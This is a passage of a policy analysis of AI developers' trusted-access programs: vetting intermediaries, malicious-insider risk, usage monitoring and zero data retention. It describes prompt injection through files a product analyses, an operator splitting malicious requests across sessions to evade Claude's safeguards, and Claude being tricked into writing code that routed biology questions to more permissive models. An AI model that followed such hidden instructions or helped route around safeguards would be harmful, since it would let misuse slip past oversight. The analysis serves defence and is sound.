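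Anthropic's previous risk report came out in February 2026, while the filters were still off. It rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, but Anthropic now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its rating for February to low, or "low but not negligible" in the wording Clubic gives. Anthropic also thinks it is now more likely to have other, similar problems that it doesn't know about.

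That last admission matters most for claims about users. A reviewer in February could have checked every customer who had passed Anthropic's vetting and still missed 50,000 people, because Anthropic had left them out of its assessment. Even if Anthropic had included them, it would have been extremely hard to support a claim that none of them was malicious, because a 95% chance of that being true would have required the vendors' screening to have an error rate of about one in a million.

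Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, can request an external review of Anthropic's report but had not done so when thezvi (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He still considers the report a moderately positive sign, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. Anthropic says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so we can't tell whether other companies had better controls or just disclosed less.

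### Rules for cloud accounts and products

Anthropic itself vets cloud platforms' customers who want its less restricted cybersecurity models, rather than letting the platforms decide who gets them. An applicant creates an Anthropic account, runs a command that shows she administers her company's cloud account, and then applies to Anthropic. Customers of other companies' platforms that run on Claude apply in a similar way, using an enrolment link they request from the platform.

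Linking the accounts shows that a verified organization controls the cloud account, but not who uses it. The organization can also link more accounts later without applying again. If the testing company ran its hospital product from a linked account, the hospitals' staff might get the loosened safeguards too. Anthropic tells customers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, so the separation depends partly on the customer setting it up correctly.

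Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, which helps prevent this kind of spillover. An organization needs an approval for each service or product it offers to customers, and Anthropic divides these offerings into three types.

| Type | Who directs the model | What customers get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The approved company's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
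| Constrained product | The company, through the product's design | Results, but not the model's raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Customers may prompt the model themselves | May include the model's own answers | Not yet available |

The company has to explain how the service or product works, give a security contact and name an officer who signs off on the application. A company that offers the service or product without approval can be removed from the program. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, which is enough time to read a description and try the product, but probably not to audit the company's customers.

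Managed services still leave some vetting to the company. A dishonest client could order a test of a system that belongs to someone else, then use the finished report to break in. The staff therefore have to confirm who owns the system before testing it, as they would without AI. If they skip this check, reviewing the report afterward is too late to help.

A constrained product has to prevent customers from directing the model. A customer might hide instructions in a file that the product analyses, and the model might follow them. A developer shouldn't rely on the product maker's description, because the developer's own testers can pose as customers and try to take control of the model.

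The rule against unconstrained products prevents a security company from selling its customers a chatbot with loosened safeguards. This may seem harsh on an honest company, but its customers can apply to Anthropic themselves if its platform takes part in the program. Under these rules, either Anthropic has vetted the organization whose people prompt the model, or only the approved company directs it. A safety case can use this principle even if the developer never learns the hospitals' names.

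Anthropic also restricts platforms where it can't review how people use its models. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic requires this review by default, so for now only organizations it has already exempted from data retention can use the program there. Without human review or the usual record-keeping, the safety case for these customers has to rest more heavily on the original vetting.

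*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organizations will be able to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This protects confidential information, such as a hospital's security flaws, but could let a dishonest customer withhold or delete the evidence against it. A reviewer should ask whether Anthropic can get the records it needs without the customer's cooperation.

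### What to demand from an intermediary

Some of the necessary controls are already common in other industries. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, access only to what a person's role requires, audit trails, personnel screening, and separation of duties, which keeps any one person from controlling a whole process. They think such measures can probably contain the security risks from outside evaluators, but they base this on practice in other industries and report no trial with an AI developer.

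Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend similar principles after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their paper, which the British think tank RUSI published with support from Google, also covers only outside evaluators. It lists risks including stolen credentials and access that persists. It assigns each countermeasure to the developer, the evaluator or both, which helps keep each side from assuming the other has dealt with a risk.

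Before a developer counts an intermediary's users as vetted, it should demand at least the following.

| Demand | How the developer can check it |
|---|---|
| A current list of everyone who can prompt the model, with a separate log-in for each person | Compare the list with the log-ins that sent requests |
| Written vetting criteria at least as strict as the developer's own | Repeat the vetting for a random sample of users |
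| Records of use that reach a human reviewer | Send a harmless test request that should trigger a flag, and see whether it arrives |
| Access that covers only the assigned work and expires when the work ends | Try to reach other models with a worker's log-in, and try again after the end date |
| No onward access for customers or subcontractors without separate approval | Try to get the capability as a customer who hasn't passed vetting |
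| Immediate notice of breaches, staff departures and new products | Compare the intermediary's notices with its staff records and product pages |

Many of the vendors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms would have failed the second demand because they couldn't have stopped even a low-level malicious actor. The third would probably have exposed the missing flags within days if Anthropic had sent the test request through the platforms themselves. The same request sent through an ordinary customer account would have triggered the classifiers, making it look as if everything worked. The fourth demand addresses the API key incident, in which contractors used models unrelated to their work.

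These checks take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that AI companies may not have enough people experienced in running them. Small product makers may also struggle to keep the records. A developer could limit the full list to intermediaries whose users can reach dangerous capabilities, and give the others a model with its standard safeguards. The safety case would then have to treat the other intermediaries' users as members of the public, even if an intermediary describes them all as professionals.

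## Malicious insiders in vetted organizations

An organization can pass every check a developer makes and still employ someone who misuses the model. When a developer approves the forty-person testing company, it learns that the company exists, does penetration tests and has a manager who can sign on its behalf. The developer learns much less about the forty employees, whom the company hired for its own reasons, some of them years earlier.

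An insider is harder to catch than a thief or an impostor because nothing about her access is false. Her passport is genuine, her employer confirms her job, and she logs in with her own security key. Her requests are plausible too. If she asks for a working exploit against a hospital's remote-access software, it may be work for a client, and only someone who knows who her clients are could tell if it isn't.

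### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose a developer has approved n people, and each of them has a chance r of misusing their access on purpose in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them stay honest is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one malicious insider is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 200 organizations each fill the 75 seats that Anthropic allows for Red Team Access, 15,000 people have access. With a yearly rate of one malicious insider per 10,000 people, the chance of at least one in a year is about 78%, and with a rate of one per 100,000 it is about 14%. The rates and the number of organizations are assumptions.

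| Approved people | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (200 organizations with 5 seats) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (200 organizations with 25 seats) | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 15,000 (200 organizations with 75 seats) | 78% | 14% | 1.5% |

At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one malicious insider among 15,000 people also rises over time, from 14% in one year to 36% over three. To have a 95% chance of a year without any malicious insider, the developer would need a rate below about one in 290,000.

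These figures don't give the chance of a catastrophe, because most malicious insiders probably want money and may never use the model for anything severe. If one in 100 did, a malicious insider rate of one in 10,000 would mean a severe misuse rate of one in a million, and the chance of at least one such insider would fall from 78% to 1.5%. A safety case that uses this argument has to defend both the rate of malicious insiders and the share of them who would attempt severe misuse.

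Insiders sometimes work together, which breaks the assumption of independence. If they always came in pairs, the same average rate of one in 10,000 would give a 53% chance of at least one pair. That is lower than if insiders acted independently, but not much more reassuring, because two colleagues can cover for each other.

### What research can say about the real rate

Researchers have studied malicious insiders for decades, but mostly those who were caught. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, for example, has collected many cases. Such collections can show how insiders behave and what gave them away. To calculate the rate of malicious behavior, researchers would also need to know how many people with similar access did nothing wrong, which employers rarely publish, and how many offenders were never caught, which employers can't know.

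Espionage is one of the few fields with a usable count of malicious insiders. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people, or about three a year. If roughly three million people held security clearances in a typical year, the rate was about one in a million a year.

That figure is best treated as a lower bound, because it excludes unidentified spies and insiders who stole for ordinary criminals. It may also be a poor guide to AI customers. The government often investigates people before clearing them more thoroughly than a small security firm could, and many clearance holders never see anything a foreign state would pay much for.

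The rate of insider misuse probably also depends on how much the access is worth. In September 2023, a Russian broker of hacking tools advertised prices of $200,000 to $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. An employee who would never steal office equipment might be tempted by those prices, and a criminal group might try to recruit her. A rate measured among ordinary staff could be too low for people who can obtain working exploits from a model.

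Individual cases can't establish the rate of malicious insiders. A company found to have employed two criminals has an alarming rate, but it came to public attention only because of them. Until better data exist, a safety case would have to use a range of rates and show whether its conclusion still holds at the highest.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Individual cases can still show what screening misses. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland for about two decades. He had helped investigators analyse material from the letters.

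Ivins killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice concluded that he acted alone and closed the case in 2010. A year later, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence by itself couldn't establish where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues never believed he was guilty. The FBI had also pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

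There is less dispute about what the laboratory's screening missed. A panel of experts reviewed Ivins' psychiatric records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The Army could have obtained the information by following up on what he disclosed. The finding matters even if Ivins was innocent, because it shows that a laboratory with some of the strictest access rules in the country didn't use available information. But a developer can hardly ask customers to collect their employees' psychiatric records, and most people with such a history never harm anyone.

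### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Peter Williams would have impressed almost any reviewer. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency on a team that searched for hidden flaws in products meant for classified networks. In 2016, he joined a company that later became part of Trenchant, a defense contractor that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker.

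Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams copied the code to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then removed anything that pointed to him or his employer and signed the sales contracts as "John Taylor". The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, and he received about $1.3 million.

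In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of the investigator. The inquiry found no break-in from outside, and Trenchant later fired one of Williams' subordinates, who denies stealing anything. Williams sold another tool in June 2025, days before FBI agents interviewed him. He confessed in August, when they confronted him with evidence.

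He pleaded guilty, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million, less than the $35 million prosecutors had asked for.

A background check in 2016 could not have found Williams's crime, which began in 2022. Someone reviewing his finances later might have noticed the watches, the jewelry and more than $718,000 spent on holidays. But Williams earned over $775,000 in 2024 alone, so a reviewer could easily have attributed the spending to his salary. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* also reports that Williams attributed his crime to burnout, depression and money worries. Prosecutors blamed greed. Either motive probably developed after he had passed his employer's checks.

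### The incident responders who used ransomware

Companies hit by ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, often hire specialists to negotiate with the attackers. Angelo Martino did this for DigitalMint while secretly working for the attackers. The Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes how members of the ransomware group BlackCat paid him for the negotiating positions of five DigitalMint clients. The clients paid a combined $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

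DigitalMint could read the official negotiation chat, and Martino's messages there looked legitimate. When he negotiated for a hospitality company, he pleaded that it was losing money and called its $1 million offer "very serious". Privately, he had told BlackCat to keep refusing until he learned the most the company would pay. The company eventually paid almost $16.5 million.

Martino also carried out attacks with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, an incident response manager at Sygnia. They gave BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom in return for its software and extortion platform, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left each man with roughly $320,000.

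Martin and Goldberg received four years each in April 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July. The court scheduled a hearing for September 17 to decide how much restitution Martino owes.

DigitalMint told CyberScoop that its controls included background checks. Court records indicate that Martino was already involved in crime when the firm hired him in 2022, and the Department of Justice says Martin joined the firm after the conspiracy had begun. The company says in CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks* that it knew nothing of either man's earlier schemes. A criminal record check finds only people the authorities have already caught. Martino had worked for well-known firms such as Booz Allen Hamilton, and Martin and Goldberg were veterans, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks*.

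DigitalMint suspended Martino's access only after the Department of Justice contacted the firm in April 2025, two years after he began betraying its clients. A developer that relied on DigitalMint to find malicious users would have waited just as long.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea has placed thousands of technology workers in remote jobs abroad, mainly to earn money for the government. In one case, Christina Chapman of Arizona helped these workers get jobs at 309 US companies using the stolen identities of 68 Americans. The employers sent laptops to her home, where she kept them running so the workers could connect from abroad and appear to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. A judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison in July 2025.

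These workers had deceived their employers about who they were, but an AI developer would see them as insiders, because the employer would sincerely list them as staff and confirm their jobs. A background check would return the clean record of a real American who had never applied for the job.

KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired such a worker in 2024. By its own account, he passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen identity and a photo altered with AI. Its security team noticed when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and cut him off the same day. A worker who did his job and used the AI model on the side would have been much harder to notice.

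### Controls inside the customer's organization

A developer can ask its customers to screen their own staff, limit their access and monitor them. Anthropic takes a Red Team customer's word that it has done background checks, and the published requirements don't specify what a check must cover or how often the customer must repeat it.

Checks did badly in these cases, but the cases can't show how well checks work in general, because court records leave out the people whom a check kept from getting the job. The safest conclusion is that checks are useful against people with a known record and much weaker against those whose crimes are undiscovered or still to come. Repeating the checks would help with the second group. Comparing the employee with their passport in a live meeting would help against the North Korean method.

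Named teams and seat caps reduce the number of people with access who could turn malicious. In the illustrative case, cutting 75 seats to 25 lowers the chance of having at least one malicious insider from 78% to 39% at the higher rate, and from 14% to 5% at the lower one. But the cut could also remove specialists who would have noticed a colleague's misuse.

Restricting access to a named team is a weaker limit than it sounds, because Anthropic asks an in-house red team for an approximate headcount, not a list of members. An insider who is the administrator adding people to the tier can probably add an accomplice and describe him as a new recruit. A developer could close this gap by having a second manager confirm each addition.

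Red Team customers also attest to controls on devices and outgoing connections. Specialized Access adds malware protection and single sign-on, which lets an employer manage staff log-ins in one place and close them when someone leaves. These measures make it harder to send a stolen exploit out over the company's network. They wouldn't necessarily stop someone from copying it to a portable drive, as Williams did, unless the company also blocked such drives. Nor would device controls necessarily stop a scheme like Chapman's, since the employers owned the laptops in Chapman's house and could manage them.

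Requiring a second person's approval addresses the insider more directly, because she can no longer act alone. A company could approve each job rather than each prompt, since a tester may send hundreds of prompts in a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. The approval would record the client, the systems and the dates, and someone other than the tester would obtain the client's permission. The company could then limit the model's access to that job.

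Anthropic similarly requires in-house teams to get each test approved in advance. If the customer enforced this rule, it would be a serious obstacle for a tester who wanted to attack an unrelated company. It is less useful for exploit development, where there may be no particular target to approve. It also fails if the approver is an accomplice, as could have happened if DigitalMint had asked Martin to check Martino's work.

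Logs are valuable only if the insider can't alter them or decide who reads them. Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all activity and logs on Trenchant's secure network. He knew how to take code without setting off the alarms, and described the method to the FBI in July 2025. By then he had overseen Trenchant's own inquiry, and even perfect logs would have been of limited use while the people reading them reported to him. A customer could send a copy of its logs to an auditor or a parent company that the team's managers don't control, and have people from outside the team run any inquiry.

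A hosted model has an advantage against malicious insiders because the developer can keep its own record of requests where the insider cannot access it. This advantage disappears under zero data retention, and it may shrink under Anthropic's planned customer-controlled storage if the insider administers that storage.

Usage logs don't record what an insider does elsewhere. Martino dealt with BlackCat through separate channels that his employer couldn't see. Similarly, a tester could ask the model for an exploit as part of a genuine job, photograph the screen and use the exploit at home, and every logged request would still match an approved client.

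Nobody has measured how much these controls together reduce the rate of malicious insiders among an AI developer's customers. Even if they halved a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one malicious insider among 15,000 people would still be 53%. The controls are more likely to limit how long an insider operates and how much she can take. This fits the "assume breach" principle that Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, which means designing controls with the expectation that someone will get past them.

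### What a model adds for someone who is already skilled

A defender of vetted access could reply that these insiders were dangerous without AI. Williams could take finished exploits from his employer, and Martino's group rented its ransomware. If approved professionals already have the skills and tools to do harm, giving them a better model might not add much risk. The published example safety case makes a similar assumption by counting only help to novices as added risk.

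The reply is right about Martino's most profitable crime. His clients paid $75.3 million after he revealed how much they could afford, and a model would have given him almost no help with that. The attacks that required technical skill earned the three men's group about $1.2 million. The reply is also largely right about North Korean workers who only want a salary.

The reply is less convincing when the insider's output depends on time and labour. Williams sold eight components in just over three years, all taken from his employer. He may have written some of the code himself, so he probably didn't lack skill. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's own figure doesn't show what one employee could do in secret, but it suggests a skilled insider with such a model could make new exploits much faster than Williams could steal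 old ones.

New exploits would also be harder to trace than stolen ones. Trenchant discovered the theft because its code had turned up with a foreign broker. If Williams had instead sold exploits he developed with a model, the company would have had no stolen code to recognize.

A model could also increase the number of victims. Martino, Martin and Goldberg attacked five companies in about eight months, and four of them refused to pay. The state-sponsored group GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organizations and used Claude for most of the tactical work. The comparison is rough, since that group probably had more people and other aims. But time limits how many targets even a skilled insider can attack, so looking only at an insider's existing skills isn't enough to judge how much harm a model could add.

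A third possible effect is help with work outside the insider's own specialty. Information Age, citing court documents, reports that Goldberg provided the initial access to the victims' networks, while BlackCat supplied the ransomware. A negotiator with a sufficiently capable model might not have needed Goldberg, in which case he would have kept a larger share of the ransom and had one fewer accomplice who could confess or make a mistake. In biology, a specialist in one pathogen might likewise get help with the steps she doesn't know, if her access tier allows it.

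A developer could test these effects by giving experienced professionals the same tasks with and without the restricted model. The group without it should still have ordinary security tools and the public models, because a real insider would have them too. The developer could compare how long each task takes, how many systems each person can handle in a week, and how well each person works outside their specialty. Anthropic's benchmark for its access tiers doesn't measure these effects, because it compares levels of safeguards rather than professionals with and without the model.

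The result would also affect the case for having the program at all. If the restricted model makes an honest penetration tester much faster, it will probably do the same for a dishonest colleague. A developer can't easily claim that the model helps defenders a lot and malicious insiders very little unless its help is more useful for defense than for attack. That is plausible for a product that lists flaws and suggests fixes, but much less so for a tier meant to provide working exploits.

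## Watching use after approval and withdrawing access

Suppose a penetration tester wrote in her application that she tests banking websites. Six months later, the model receives a request from her account for a way into a water plant's control system. She may have a new client, or someone may be misusing the account. No reviewer could have foreseen this request when she applied, but the developer can now compare it with her application.

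Monitoring adds to vetting by comparing a user's conduct with the purpose the developer approved. It can also expose people whose records look good. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. The affiliate would have looked like a successful security researcher to a reviewer who checked only the bounties.

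### From a flag to a decision

The process usually starts with an alert from a classifier. When a member of the public asks for an exploit, the classifier can block the request. In a tier that allows exploit development, the same alert is weak evidence of misuse, because honest testers trigger it in their ordinary work.

Suppose 15,000 people have access and ten of them are malicious. If the monitoring flags nine of the ten each month, along with 1% of the honest users, reviewers have 159 accounts to examine, and about one in 18 is malicious. If it instead flags 20% of the honest users, reviewers have about 3,000 accounts, and only one in 330 is malicious. At an hour per account, that would take 19 full-time reviewers, who would see a real case so rarely that they might stop looking carefully. The developer could flag fewer honest users by looking for departures from the approved purpose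 instead of everything that resembles hacking.

The next step is to group the alerts by account, because each request may look harmless on its own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, ask about remote access or what security tools can detect.

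Sometimes the developer also has to group accounts when monitoring use. Anthropic found an Iranian operator who used free accounts in 16 separate organizations to develop malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks across later sessions.

A human reviewer then reads the grouped requests alongside the application. In the water plant example, the reviewer could ask the tester for the owner's written permission. Meanwhile, the developer could suspend her access to the tier but let her keep using the ordinary model. In the published example safety case, the developer also suspends access before issuing a warning. That order makes sense if a thief may be using the account, since a warning alone might prompt the thief to work faster.

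If the tester can't explain the request, the developer may ban her. A ban stops the activity on that account, but it also stops the developer from observing her. Anthropic notes that researchers sometimes reveal secrets to Claude that could help governments prepare for threats, so a developer has some reason to watch a suspect for longer before banning her. Waiting might be defensible when a research project is in its early stages, but not when an account is attacking hospitals.

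In serious cases, the developer can also inform the authorities and other AI companies, which may serve the same customer. The last step is an appeal, which depends on someone having kept the records.

### Five biological research projects

Anthropic's threat report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved.

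| Research | Who was using Claude | What the biological classifiers did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that affect its spread and its ability to evade immunity | A customer of an unofficial platform serving dozens of life scientists; the work was planned for a military research institute | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | Anthropic blocked the requests, investigated and banned the accounts in May 2026; the operator returned within days |
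| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution, in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | Kept the work off the stronger models | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses | A reseller's customer, applying for a grant for a state-associated laboratory | Did not block it | About an hour for the whole application |
| A collection of venom peptides and a system for optimizing them | A researcher in a state-supported program | Mostly did not block it | Not reported; banned in May 2026 |
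| Computer redesign of toxins | A researcher in a national research program | Mostly did not block it | Not reported, but quarterly progress reports suggest months; banned in May 2026 |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the application. Anthropic investigated further because the case involved both this subject and the military institute. It found that the platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around regional blocks and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relays, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

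The project continued after the bans. The platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention, and Claude helped edit the project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, a term that sounds less alarming than gain of function. The operator also had Claude write much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Claude had been told that the code was a fix for excessive refusals.

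Anthropic could not determine whether any of the five projects was hostile, because the same experiments can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. The scientists may not have known either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed their work was basic or defensive science. An interviewer could have received honest answers from them without learning anything about the program's purpose.

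Anthropic closed the accounts anyway. According to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. This reasoning is persuasive when one mistake could be catastrophic, but it means Anthropic may have banned scientists doing nothing wrong.

The company closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases because the users had evaded its regional restrictions, so it didn't have to prove anything about their research. A developer couldn't use that reason to ban an approved biologist at a university in a supported country. It would have to decide whether her work still matched the approved purpose, and these cases provide little evidence of how well a developer can do that.

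Many of the safeguards in these cases were lighter than those on Anthropic's most capable models. None of the five projects used a Fable or Mythos model, and the influenza researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. But the orthopoxvirus application was written entirely with Opus 5, a much newer model. The classifiers mostly let the venom and toxin research through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

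Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's account. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat the company's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. That is only one post, but the objection is fair, because nobody can check the work of an unnamed scientist at an unnamed institution. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it uses the cases to argue for trusted-access programs and data retention, both of which it had already adopted.

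Two outside experts, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and took the findings seriously. Volz doesn't say whether they saw the conversations. Weber described the users as state-sponsored developers of biological weapons, but Anthropic does not assert in the report that the scientists intended harm. An independent reviewer could read the conversations in confidence and publish a judgment without naming anyone.

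Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An institution's name is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a poor basis for judging what a particular scientist is doing.

### Monitoring without keeping the data

A penetration tester has good reason to want zero data retention. Her prompts may describe flaws that her client hasn't fixed, so anyone who stole the developer's logs could use them to attack the client's network. Banks, law firms and drug companies also hold information that only certain people may see.

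However, zero data retention prevents the developer from connecting requests over time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. These systems could block an openly malicious request but would miss Houze's example, in which the two conversations are suspicious only together. Human reviewers have nothing to read afterwards, with narrow exceptions such as images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI still keeps.

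In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days when they used its Mythos and Fable models. It then deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed compromises.

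| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can investigate the content | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention alone | The developer keeps none | The customer, if it keeps its own logs | Available to eligible customers |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | In use for Mythos and Fable models, with exemptions |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys | The customer | Public beta since November 23 |
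| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's with encryption keys the customer controls | The customer | Rollout began in September |

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored records for signs of an attack. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) describes the scans as occasional and 15 minutes long. The software looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, including signs of stolen credentials. If it finds a problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the related conversations.

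Anthropic calls the alert record a "Safety Case", although it is an incident file, not an argument that a system is safe. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the record lists the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

It isn't clear how much the team can read. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety records are stored in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. If so, the team may need the company's own logs to find out what a flagged employee asked. On Anthropic's platform, the system covers requests sent through the main API but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or managed agent sessions.

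OpenAI's system similarly sends the company a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the prompts or answers. OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would hide customers' requests from the company even while the model processes them. The processing happens in an isolated hardware environment, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Any classifier that needs to read the requests would presumably have to run there too. The test was still closed to the public in late November.

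In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. He thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic now also offers the arrangement he attributed to OpenAI.

This arrangement should work well against a thief, because the customer wants to catch him too. It is weaker against an insider or a dishonest customer. At the forty-person testing company, the security team that receives the alerts may also use the model, so an insider could close the alert about her own account.

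Anthropic could still count the alerts and suspend a customer that doesn't respond to them. For a tier that provides working exploits, it could also require that alerts go to someone outside the approved team and that the customer hand over the relevant transcripts in serious cases. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't mention either requirement. It also gives no figures for how many attacks the scans catch or how many honest users they flag.

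The same announcement gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. So for part of the autumn, neither the 30-day records nor their replacement covered some customers, even though Anthropic had called such records essential for these models.

Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic will let eligible organizations use the new system only once it is generally available, and a public beta may not count. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially on third-party platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user.

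### How withdrawing access fails

A banned user can return under another identity, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did. Banned users also keep everything the model has already produced for them. Anthropic closed the account of someone, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform runs on local computers with other models, so the ban stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the finished system. Similarly, a penetration tester who loses her access keeps every exploit she has saved.

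Users sometimes keep access after it should have been withdrawn. Suppose 15% of 15,000 approved users change jobs each year and their employers take an average of 30 days to close their accounts. At any time, about 185 former employees would still have access. Even if they were all honest, the claim that every user works for an approved organization would be false.

The developer could rely less on customers to report departures by making each person's access expire every 90 days unless a manager confirms that the person still needs it. A contractor's access could end on the last day of the contract. Reminders would be important because a forgotten renewal could cut off an honest tester in the middle of a job.

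Developers also cut off honest users by mistake, as may have happened to some of the Russian passport holders and Daybreak Blue users. A mistaken ban can especially harm a penetration tester, who may miss a deadline and have to explain to her client why an AI company considered her suspicious. Suspending only the higher tier during the review would reduce the harm.

An appeal is harder to decide under zero data retention because the developer can't reread the conversations. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI's customers may choose to share relevant data to support an appeal. An innocent company may therefore have to reveal the confidential material it wanted to protect, and a company without its own logs may have nothing to send.

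If a developer keeps a flagged request but deletes the rest after 30 days, whoever reviews a later appeal might not see the harmless work that explained the request. The developer could avoid this by preserving all the records it holds for an account as soon as it suspends the user. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should review the appeal.

### When to vet a user again

A developer can't repeat the full vetting every week, but some events should prompt it to check at least part of the original application again:

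- **A change of ownership.** The new owner may have different plans for the access, and a criminal group could buy an approved company. The developer should identify the new owner and confirm who still works there.
- **A new role.** A tester who moves into sales no longer needs exploit help, even though her employer and log-in are the same.
- **A jump in volume.** The company may have won a large contract, but a thief or a reseller could also be using the account.
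- **A new subject.** A tester of banking websites who starts asking about water plants should be able to show the new client's permission.
- **A new location or product.** Staff in another country may not meet the original criteria, and a new product could give the company's customers access to the model.
- **A more capable model.** Evidence that was good enough for help with malware analysis may be too weak for a model that writes exploits.
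- **Unanswered alerts.** A customer that ignores repeated warnings may be careless or complicit, and in either case the developer can't rely on its supervision.

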